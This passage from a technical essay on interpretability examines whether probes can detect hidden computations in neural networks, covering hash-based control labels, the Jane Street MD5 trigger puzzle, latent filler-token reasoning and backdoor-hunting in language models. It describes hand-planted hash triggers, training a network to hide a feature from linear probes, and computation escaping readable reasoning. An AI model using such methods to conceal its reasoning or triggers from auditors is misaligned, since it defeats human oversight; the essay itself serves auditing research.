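| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it lets the probe memorise most of the random tags. That probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2 per cent.

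Control accuracy also depends on the activations. The linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the random tags at ELMo's first layer but about 65 per cent at its second, where individual words seem to be harder to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its method trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, although other tests suggested that the prompt learned little by itself. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

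*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so a probe that memorises random tags scores badly even if it is accurate.

### Digest bits as control labels

A hash function is a convenient source of arbitrary labels. The researcher picks a key and labels each item with the first bit of the SHA-256 digest of the key followed by the item. Anyone who has the key can reproduce the labels without a stored file, and each new key gives a new control task. To match a real property that is true of 30 per cent of the items, the researcher can read the first 32 bits of the digest as a number and label the item 1 when that number is below 0.3 × 2^32.

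What is hashed determines what the control tests. Hashing each word gives the control task of Hewitt and Liang. Hashing a token's position would show how much a probe can achieve by recognising positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests this with random labels. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without that reasoning. Earlier states lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

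Control accuracy also depends on the number of distinct items. Geiger and colleagues used control tasks on a language model trained to compare sentences. For quantifiers and negations, selectivity was near zero because the probes could memorise the labels of the few possible combinations. Longer phrases had so many combinations that control accuracy was close to chance.

Random strings of 20 letters are an extreme case, since they practically never repeat. If the researcher hashes the whole string, no correctly run probe should score measurably above 50 per cent on held-out strings. The researcher can draw the key after recording the activations, so that the model can't have computed the labels. If a probe then does better than chance, either the experiment contains an error or the model and probe together have learned a keyed hash from examples, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

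Digest bits can also reveal duplicates between the training and test sets. If 5 per cent of the test strings also appear in the training set, a probe that has memorised them scores 52.5 per cent, because identical strings have identical digests. On 10,000 test strings, that is five standard errors above chance. If each row's label were a separate coin flip instead, the two copies of a string would often have different labels, and the score would stay near 50 per cent.

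### Why training accuracy is misleading

Like any probe, the control needs a score on held-out inputs. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 exactly how many random labels a linear probe can fit. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents the theorem for m points in d dimensions, each with a random label of 0 or 1. The points must be in general position, meaning roughly that no unusual alignments occur among them. The probability that some weighted sum separates the two labels perfectly is

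```
2^(1−m) × [ C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1) ]
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2d, it is exactly one half.

For large d, the probability drops sharply around that point. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has about a 98 per cent chance of being able to fit random labels perfectly on 8,000 strings, a 50 per cent chance on 8,192, and about a 1 per cent chance on 8,400. With fewer than 8,000 strings, we should expect a perfect training score even if the labels have nothing to do with the activations.

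A perfect fit to far more than 2d examples would be informative. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) uses this to distinguish functions computed by simple threshold units from random ones, since only the threshold functions remain separable as examples accumulate. But imperfect training scores are still misleading. A probe fitted by least squares to 10,000 strings with random labels would find a perfect fit practically impossible, yet it would get about 80 per cent of its training labels right.

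### What the control cannot detect

A hash control catches false positives that come from duplicates, some kinds of leak, scoring on the training data, or reporting the best of many layers, but not those that come from correlated shortcuts. In Järviniemi's experiment, for example, a probe that read only the user's gender would have scored about 65 per cent on the condition and 50 per cent on a hash of the profile. A hash control can also miss a leak that affects only the real labels, such as a prompt that contains the answer.

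The control doesn't measure false negatives, because a broken probe that always outputs 0 scores 50 per cent on hash labels, just as a good probe does. Only tests on models with a planted bit can measure how often a probe misses the bit.

Choosing probes for their selectivity can make false negatives more common. In a second task, Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on. The simplest probe, which multiplies pairs of activations, reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, while one with two hidden layers reached 93.9 per cent. The simple probe was more selective but missed some sentence structure that the larger one recovered. A researcher who prefers the most selective probe for a hidden bit may likewise choose a linear one, which would miss a bit that the model stores as an XOR.

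## Would ordinary training produce computations that behave like a hash?

The designers of SHA-256 made sure that examples would reveal nothing about it, but gradient descent found the computations that worry auditors. This suggests that hashes are a misleading example. If gradient descent could find a computation, that computation must have some structure that examples reveal, and a probe trained on labelled examples should be able to find it too.

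### The argument from trainability

A version of this argument appears in a LessWrong discussion of *Zoom In*, an article by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. *Zoom In* claims that neural networks consist of features connected into circuits, and that people can understand both. One commenter asked whether the same could be true of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch each square of a grid on or off depending on its neighbours. Predicting one square a million steps ahead seems to require simulating every step.

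Another commenter replied that many computations probably aren't interpretable, and gave SHA-256 as an example. But the physical world is full of things like trees and cars, which recur and behave similarly despite differences in detail, so a network trained on that world could well reflect its structure. Someone in the discussion also pointed out that the Game of Life has more structure than the questioner assumed. The Hashlife algorithm uses its repeated patterns to skip huge numbers of steps, which nobody can do with SHA-256.

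The reply gives a good reason to expect readable features in trained networks, but it doesn't rule out unreadable steps between them. Two participants in the same discussion commented on this possibility, though neither offered measurements. One suggested that a recurrent network could follow a table of states and transitions that is hard to decipher but still affects the output. The other thought it unlikely that anything as important as deception would be obscure unless something was actively hiding it.

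### Where the argument holds and where it weakens

The argument is right if developers trained a model to output f, because the model's last layer is already a linear probe for f. A researcher can copy that layer's weights instead of training a probe.

There is no such guarantee for the values that a model computes on the way to f. Training rewards only the output, so an intermediate value has to be readable only by the layers that use it. The model may also take different steps from the ones the researcher expects. To find the parity of four bits, one network might compute the parity of each pair and then combine the two. Another might count the ones, s, and convert the count directly:

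```
parity = s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3)
```

Both networks always give the right answer, but a probe for the parity of the first pair can score at most 62.5 per cent on the second network's hidden layer. The low score correctly reflects that this network never computes the pair's parity.

The argument also depends on the model and the probe learning from the same kind of evidence. The small multiplication networks described earlier succeeded only when their training included the intermediate steps. Language models train on text that contains many worked solutions. A probe trained only on final answers, using a layer before the model has computed them, lacks those steps, as the failed networks did.

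Finally, a probe usually has far less training data than the model had. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that a standard fully connected network needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) training steps, each with new examples, to learn the XOR of k unknown bits out of d. For d = 4,096, that is about 4,000 steps for two bits, 17 million for three and 69 billion for four. A probe with 10,000 training strings could therefore learn to combine two directions at best, while a model trained on trillions of tokens might have learned to combine four. This comparison is rough because the conjecture ignores constant factors. The gap in data matters only at layers where the model hasn't yet combined the directions, since a probe on a later layer can read the result.

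### Learning to compute over dots

Pfau and colleagues' experiment with rows of dots gives an example of a computation that a network can perform but doesn't learn from answers alone. The network had four layers and 34 million parameters, and trained on ten million lists. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the right answer is "true" because the last three entries sum to zero modulo 10 in both digits. With lists of 12 three-digit entries, accuracy was 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without them, although the network without dots made five times as many passes through its data.

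The dots help because the search splits into many small sums that don't depend on each other. Each dot's position can hold the sum of one pair of entries, and the next layer can check whether a third entry cancels it.

In the successful runs, half of the training sequences had the pair sums written out in place of dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on sequences with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. They also tried a different written working that checked three entries in one digit and moved on to the next digit only if the first sum was zero. Eight of nine networks trained with this working did no better with dots than without them. Each step of this working depends on the previous result, but the network processes all the dots in parallel.

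The computation was hard to learn but easy to read once a network had learned it. Pfau and colleagues froze a trained network, gave it fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer to produce the answer. It reached 98 per cent accuracy with 60 per cent of the dots. As a control, they repeated this with a network trained on lists simple enough to solve without dots, which needed at most 2 per cent of them. The retrained layer therefore wasn't relying on the dots to do its own computing.

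Training a model to use filler tokens is still difficult. Baherwani and colleagues tried fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on examples and training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but neither gave a benefit that lasted after training. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with filler tokens grouped into fixed memory blocks.

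### What recent models solve without written steps

Some recent large language models nevertheless benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics questions immediately. Some prompts added filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and others repeated the question several times. The arithmetic problems were nested expressions with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not benefit. The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability existed for more than a year before anyone reported it.

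A second post by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), tested models on questions that require chaining facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used small systems of equations in which the model has to work out each value from the previous one.

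| Model | Task | Question only | With filler or repeats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | nested arithmetic | 10.5% | 10.8% | Greenblatt, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nested arithmetic | 46.8% | 59.8% | Greenblatt, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | competition mathematics | 45.2% | 51.2% | Greenblatt, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | nested arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | four-digit multiplication | 98.5% | 100.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
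| Gemini 3 Pro | two linked facts | 46% | 60% | Greenblatt, 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | three linked facts | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt, 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3 | systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |

Progress has been fast. GPT-5.2 solved only 23 per cent of the arithmetic problems, while GPT-5.5 solved almost all of them. But Baherwani and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models, because they couldn't control how each company ran its model. Qwen3.5-397B answered 99.3 per cent of the multiplications correctly through a commercial service, but only 90.6 per cent when the researchers ran it themselves.

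It is also unclear how much of the gain from filler comes from extra computation. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still improved multiplication, so this gain must have come from something other than computation on the problem at those positions.

Every model that Greenblatt tested was still at or near chance on chains of four linked facts. The models did better at recalling several separate facts and adding them up, which they can do largely in parallel. Part of the difficulty with chains is recall, since Claude Opus 4.5 followed four links more than 75 per cent of the time when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the question.

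Unlike written reasoning, filler can't make the chain of computation longer. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result back to the first layer, and each position still has only the model's own layers to work with. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a very large number of dots, a transformer can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can. A 40-layer model therefore couldn't use dots to run all 129 layers of the hand-built SHA-256 network. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as written reasoning.

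Within these short chains, the intermediate values are often easy to read. In one problem used by Brauer and colleagues, the model is given "ab=51; da=2ab-21" and must find 3da − 79, which requires working out that da is 81. To find such hidden values without labels or training, they applied the logit lens to the activations at the filler positions and looked for numbers that scored higher than they did on other problems. In DeepSeek V3, the hidden value was one of the top two numbers in 82 per cent of the problems the model solved.

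On sums of two recalled facts, the two facts were the two highest-scoring tokens in only 35 per cent of cases. A second language model, given the 50 highest-scoring tokens, identified both facts in 82 per cent of cases. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum, its activations usually contained the two facts but not their total.

These results support the argument from trainability, but only for computations like those Brauer and colleagues tested. They chose tasks whose intermediate values, such as a number or a city, have names, and their method can't find a value that the model stores in a form unrelated to its vocabulary.

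### Which computations lack partial credit

A nearly correct computation of a hash predicts the digest no better than a completely wrong one. In most arithmetic, a partly correct computation does improve predictions. Even the multiplication networks that failed to learn the whole task got most digits right. Partial success probably helps in planning too, since a model that anticipates only the next step should do better than one that anticipates nothing.

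A chain of facts is closer to a hash, because one wrong link usually makes the answer wrong. But a model can learn each link separately, from texts that state only that fact, and it doesn't always learn to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

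Some ordinary calculations do give little or no partial credit. The remainder when a ten-digit number is divided by 7 depends on every digit. A network that ignores one random digit and handles the other nine correctly is right at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Checksums, such as the last digit of a credit card number, are similar because they are designed to change when any digit changes. Parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, is the extreme case, because a network that ignores one random bit does no better than guessing.

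*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains why training makes so little progress on parity. The paper studies networks arranged as a tree, in which each node combines two inputs. It proves that parity creates no false minima of the usual kind, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. There is therefore always a path downhill, but it is almost flat when the network has learned half of the parity. For n bits, the path has order at least n/2, which means roughly that changing the remaining parts by a small amount ε reduces the error by only about ε^(n/2). With 40 bits and ε = 0.1, the reduction is about 10^(−20).

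Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that a model can learn a multi-step task efficiently from such rewards if getting some of the steps right makes a correct answer more likely. Otherwise, learning may take exponential time, as it does for parity.

Suppose a model writes out T steps towards one output bit, and a single wrong step makes that bit random. If the model gets each step right half the time, getting the first step right raises its chance of a reward by 2^(−T). That is 3 percentage points for 5 steps and far too little to detect for 64. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, getting the first of 64 steps right raises its chance of a reward by 27 points. Rewards for the final answer could then teach a model to carry out a hash-like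 chain reliably, provided it had learned the individual steps elsewhere.

Showing the model part of the solution can also create partial credit. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* does this on a chain of small parities and adjusts how much it reveals during training. A model learned the task this way, while fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

The training data can also supply partial credit. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* reports that carefully tuning the input distribution can make gradients more informative about functions like parity. Real data may sometimes have a helpful distribution by chance. Suppose the label is the parity of ten bits and each bit is 1 only 5 per cent of the time. Most inputs then contain at most a single 1, so the simple rule "answer 1 if any bit is 1" is right 92 per cent of the time, and training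 can improve on it. No such rule is known for SHA-256, whose digests look just as random when most of the input bits are 0.

Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce anything as unstructured as a full hash, but it could produce smaller computations that a probe can't learn from the input, such as a remainder or a checksum. Someone who sets the weights by hand doesn't need partial credit, so an attacker could give a model a hidden trigger that depends on a hash of the prompt. The way networks learn wouldn't make that trigger easier to find.

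## How can a computation be found when a probe misses it?

The trading firm Jane Street built a network with this kind of trigger and published it as a puzzle in early 2025. Solvers received all of the network's weights and one example input, "vegetable dog", which gives an output of 0. Almost every other input also gives 0. The puzzle page included a hint to start with the last two layers.

### Solving the Jane Street puzzle

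In a later account, Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. All the weights were whole numbers, which ordinary training would practically never produce, so someone had designed the network by hand. Jane Street says the network has about 2,500 linear layers, with ReLUs between them. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives the exact number as 2,721. It dates the puzzle to February 2026, but this must be a year too late, because the model's repository is named 2025-03-10, as PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025) shows.

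The last two layers compare a 16-byte number with a fixed target. For each byte v of the number and the matching byte t of the target, they compute

```
ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)
```

If t is 100, the result is 1 for v = 100 and 0 for v = 99 or v = 101. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is 1 if every byte matches and 0 or less otherwise. For most inputs no byte matches and the total is −15. The published network outputs 0 for these inputs, presumably because a final ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. A ReLU has zero gradient for negative inputs, so the gradient of the output doesn't show how to change the input.

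Alex could read the target from the weights, but still had to find an input that made the other layers produce it. Alex first treated the whole network as a system of equations over whole numbers and gave it to a solver, which ran without finishing.

Alex then simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 per cent of the units only copied a value from the layer before, so Alex merged each of them with the unit it copied. Alex also removed ReLUs whose incoming weights were all positive, because they never received a negative number, and used one equation for units with identical inputs. These steps reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

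Many of the remaining units could take only a few values, often just 0 and 1, so Alex rewrote the problem as a list of true-or-false statements, one for each value each unit could take. He then switched to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a consistent way to mark such statements true or false. The solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

Alex then considered what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose to defeat such a search, and thought of hash functions. A plot of the layer widths showed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, and according to ChatGPT, nearly all common hash functions work in 32 blocks. This clue was imprecise, since the hash turned out to be MD5, which has 64 steps, and another solver counted 64 repeated sections, but it suggested the right kind of function. Alex ran some strings through the network, computed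 their digests under several hash functions with ordinary programs, and found that only the MD5 digests matched the second-to-last layer.

MD5 is an older hash function with a 128-bit digest. Attackers can easily produce two messages with the same MD5 digest, but nobody has a practical way to find a message that produces a given digest. The solvers had therefore stalled on a problem that cryptographers can't solve either.

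Alex also noticed that the network gave wrong digests for inputs longer than 32 characters. To find out why, Alex matched the network's units to MD5's variables, using a program that recorded each variable's values during a run and then searched each repeated block for units with the same values. The error was in the first seven layers, which store the length of the message in bits. A length of 384 needs two bytes, 128 and 1, because 384 = 128 + 256, but the network put the whole 384 into the first byte. The bug took two days to trace, was unintended and did not help with the puzzle.

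The answer came from guessing. Small hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words with a space between them. Alex had already tried all pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, about 100 million digests, and had failed. A longer list contained the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a solution that runs in about 1.2 seconds without examining the other 2,719 layers. It reads the target from the weights, assumes the function is MD5, and tries phrases from Sutton's essay as inputs. The short runtime reflects how little work remains for someone who already knows both the function and roughly where to look for the input.

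### What the right hypothesis adds

Equation solving failed because it tried to invert the hash. Comparing digests only required running MD5 forwards, which takes a laptop less than a microsecond. An unrelated function would match all 128 bits of a digest with probability 2^(−128), so even one matching input practically rules out coincidence. But a match does not show that the network computes MD5 on every input. The network accepts up to 55 characters and is wrong for most lengths between 32 and 55, which a few short test strings would not have revealed.

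Suppose a researcher had the first digest bit of many inputs as labels, but didn't know which algorithm had produced them. A probe on the early layers would have to learn most of MD5 from these examples. A probe could succeed only near the end, where the digest is available, and even there its success would depend on the exact place. The weighted sums that enter the second-to-last layer's ReLUs are the digest's bytes minus the target's bytes, give or take 1. The first digest bit is 1 when the first byte is at least 128, so a linear probe on these sums could recover it perfectly.

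The probe could not recover the first bit of the digest from the activations after the ReLUs. The first byte of the target is 199, so the three units that check it all output 0 whenever the first byte of the digest is 198 or less. That covers 199 of the 256 possible bytes, of which 128 have a first bit of 0 and 71 have a first bit of 1. The other 57 bytes all have a first bit of 1 and give a different output. The best possible guess is therefore right for 185 of the 256 bytes, or 72 per cent. A researcher who recorded the activations after the ReLUs, as is usual, would get a puzzling partial result from a network that computes the bit exactly.

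The hypothesis also makes it possible to find every intermediate value. An MD5 program that records its own steps produces about 10,000 intermediate bits per input, and comparing every bit with each of the network's 2 million units takes about 2^34 comparisons. If an unrelated unit agrees with a given bit half the time, the chance that any pair agrees on all 60 random inputs by coincidence is about 2^(−26), or one in 67 million. So 60 inputs are enough to map the network completely without any training.

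An attacker could make this harder by changing one of MD5's constants. The digests would then match no published hash function, and the researcher might wrongly drop the hypothesis. However, the steps before the changed constant would still match, so comparing intermediate values would show that the network runs a version of MD5 and where it departs from the standard. Alex located the bug in much the same way.

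Alex had advantages that an auditor of a trained model would lack. The weights were whole numbers, the layers repeated exactly, and each value had its own units. A trained network usually spreads a value over many units and adds noise. A researcher studying one can still use the hypothesis to generate labels for each intermediate value, but has to train probes to look for those values.

### Probing for intermediate values

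Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used such probes to find out when language models work out each part of arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The models wrote out their steps before answering. For each variable, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on another 2,000. They counted a value as readable at the first position where any layer's probe passed 90 per cent accuracy.

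In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, B became readable only after the model began writing its steps, and A only near the end of those steps. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models work out the values as they write, and that the written steps reflect the real computation.

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), reached a different conclusion. Its probes could read B almost perfectly before the model had written anything, so the paper concluded that models solve single-step parts in advance. The probes also found the value of C in problems where C was irrelevant to the answer, which the paper took as a sign that the models compute everything they can.

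| Value, before any written steps | Accuracy in the earlier version | Accuracy in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, one step, not needed for the answer | 99.1% | 43.7% |

In the 2026 version, an arithmetic expression such as 2+3 never appeared in both the training and the test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two single digits have a single-digit result, so without this rule nearly every test expression would also occur in training, about 90 times on average. The earlier probes had probably learned the answer to each expression from activations that contained only the digits and the sign.

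The model may still have computed something despite the lower scores. An accuracy of 50.5 per cent is far above the 18 per cent or so that the probes reached on values they could not read. The new rule is also strict, because a probe trained only on the pattern for 5 after "1+4" may miss the pattern for 5 after "2+3" if the two differ somewhat. When the researchers had the model answer without written steps, it was right 77.8 per cent of the time, so it can often do both additions internally.

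A researcher could apply the same method to a hash. Because the algorithm is public, they could calculate the contents of the registers after every round and train linear probes to predict those bits at each layer. A probe might compute some of the first round's bits itself, but it could not compute those of round 20. If later rounds became readable at later layers, that would be strong evidence that the model runs the rounds in order. The method would miss a model that reached the digest through other intermediate values, or one that stored the expected values in a form that linear probes can't read.

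### Features that a linear probe misses

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set a puzzle about a network that classifies short texts by eight features, such as whether they mention food, a colour or a country. The network gets each feature right more than 95 per cent of the time. Solvers had to find the feature that a 64-unit hidden layer does not store along its own direction.

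One solver trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer for each feature, then gave them a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5. The linear probes scored at least 0.995 for seven features. For "country", the linear probe scored only 0.487, but the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.987.

The larger probe showed that the feature was there, but not how the network stored it. The solver tested simple explanations before complicated ones. "Country" was not a combination of two other features, since the best of 63 such combinations agreed with it only 51 per cent of the time. Countries did not form a single cluster of activations. The length of the activation vector explained some of the pattern, with a score of 0.79. A quadratic formula, which can use squares and products of activations, scored 0.973, and almost all of that came from one direction. This turned out to be nearly the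 direction for "food":

```
food:     w·h is positive
country:  w·h is close to zero
```

h is the list of activations, and w is the direction that the linear probe for food found. The square of w·h alone scored 0.976 for "country". Food and countries were unrelated in the texts, so the network was using one direction for two independent features, with the sign of w·h representing food and its size representing "country".

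The solver then trained a new network to hide "country" from linear probes. During training, a linear classifier was trained to read the feature while the rest of the network was trained to prevent this. At the end, a linear probe scored 0.519, but a probe with a hidden layer still scored 0.974, and the network remained about 95 per cent accurate on all eight features.

Hidden layers in the probe worked here because a single square was enough to recover the feature and the solver had labels for it. They would not have helped with the early layers of the Jane Street network, where most of MD5 still has to be computed. They also don't remove the problem in the first version of the arithmetic study, since a more expressive probe can learn even more of the sums itself.

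### Changing the activations

A researcher can change the model's activations and see how the output changes, instead of training a classifier on them. The usual method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher needs to know roughly where the model stores a value, but not how it stores it.

The earlier version of the arithmetic study, by Kudo and colleagues, tested Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 problems. The researchers replaced the activations at the two token positions where B had been most readable, from layer 12 upwards, with those from a problem with different numbers. When the model wrote its own steps, its final answer always changed to the other problem's answer. Replacing the activations at the next three positions never changed the answer. The replacement also had no effect when the researchers forced the model to keep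 the original written steps, so the information reached the answer only through what the model wrote.

These results show that the model uses something at those two positions, but not that it had already worked out B. Patching replaces everything stored there, including the digits 2 and 3, so the model might have copied the new digits and added them later. In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed information can distort the results. They also patched the written steps, one equation and four layers at a time. The final answer depended mainly on the last steps, and hardly at all on the original problem statement. A patch that changes only the value of interest is more informative, as when Anthropic replaced "spider" with "ant", but the researcher must first find the pattern that represents that value.

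Patching could easily miss the hash in the Jane Street network. If a researcher runs the network on "vegetable dog" and replaces the activations of any middle layer with those from "hello world", the digest changes completely but the output stays 0. A researcher who watched only the output would conclude that these layers do nothing. But on "bitter lesson", changing a single bit of the digest turns the output from 1 to 0. An intervention reveals a trigger's computation only if the researcher has an input that sets off the trigger or watches the right internal layer.

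Someone who understands the last two layers can go further and replace the digest inside the network with the target. The output then becomes 1 for any input. This proves what the final check does, but it does not reveal the input that would pass it.

### Models that answer questions about activations

All these methods require the researcher to decide what to look for. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a language model, called the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives activations from the middle of that model, followed by a question in ordinary language, and learns to answer correctly.

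To create the training data, the researchers gave the model under study an instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, and then asked it an unrelated question. They recorded its activations and had another language model write questions and answers about how the model under study would behave. The full set has 16,732 examples, which cover assigned personas, goals and facts. In some examples, the researchers withheld the activations at the instruction itself, because the decoder could otherwise learn to copy the word "pirate" instead of reading its effect on later tokens.

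In one test, the model under study was secretly instructed to act as a particular person, and the decoder had to identify that person from the model's activations at the user's messages. The decoder outperformed GPT-4, which read the whole conversation instead, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The advantage was 18.7 points when all the candidates were scientists and 2.7 points when they were more varied. In another test, the decoder answered questions about a person or thing mentioned in the text and was 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes.

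The second result is harder to interpret because the decoder is a full language model with knowledge of its own. For example, one question is about the currency of "the World Cup winner Italy". The decoder may read only "Italy" from the activations and already know that Italy uses the euro. Identifying a secret persona is better evidence, since the decoder can't work out the instruction from general knowledge alone.

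Activation Oracles are later models of the same type, trained on a wider mix of tasks. Such a decoder might describe a hidden goal that nobody had thought to probe for. It would be less likely to recognise a hash, because examples about personas and goals don't teach it what the intermediate values of MD5 look like, and it could still give a fluent wrong answer. Its answers are most useful as hypotheses to check by other means. For example, if it suggested that a model compares prompts with a password, a researcher could look for the comparison and test it exactly, as Alex did.

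### What depth and position rule out

An auditor who argues that a network has too few layers for a computation needs to start from the shallowest known design. The Jane Street network uses about 42 linear layers for each of MD5's 64 steps, partly because each addition takes about 20. At that rate, a language model with 126 layers could run only three steps in one forward pass. But the hand-built SHA-256 network, which has wider layers, needs only two layers per round. An auditor using the Jane Street figure would therefore rule out many computations that could fit in the available layers.

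Token order sets a firmer limit, because activations can't depend on later tokens. In "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", no layer can contain the value of A before the model has read the 3. Kudo and colleagues work out this earliest possible position for every variable. If a probe did much better than guessing before that position, the researcher would know the experiment had a leak. After that position, neither depth nor token order can show whether the model carries out a computation short enough to fit in its layers.

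No method is guaranteed to find every hidden computation. Jane Street later set a harder puzzle with language models it had trained to behave differently when a prompt contained a secret trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that prompting the models and studying their activations failed, while working from the weights gave partial results on some of them. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the trigger in the warm-up model. Three fully identified the trigger and behaviour of the first of the three main models, and nobody did so for the other two.
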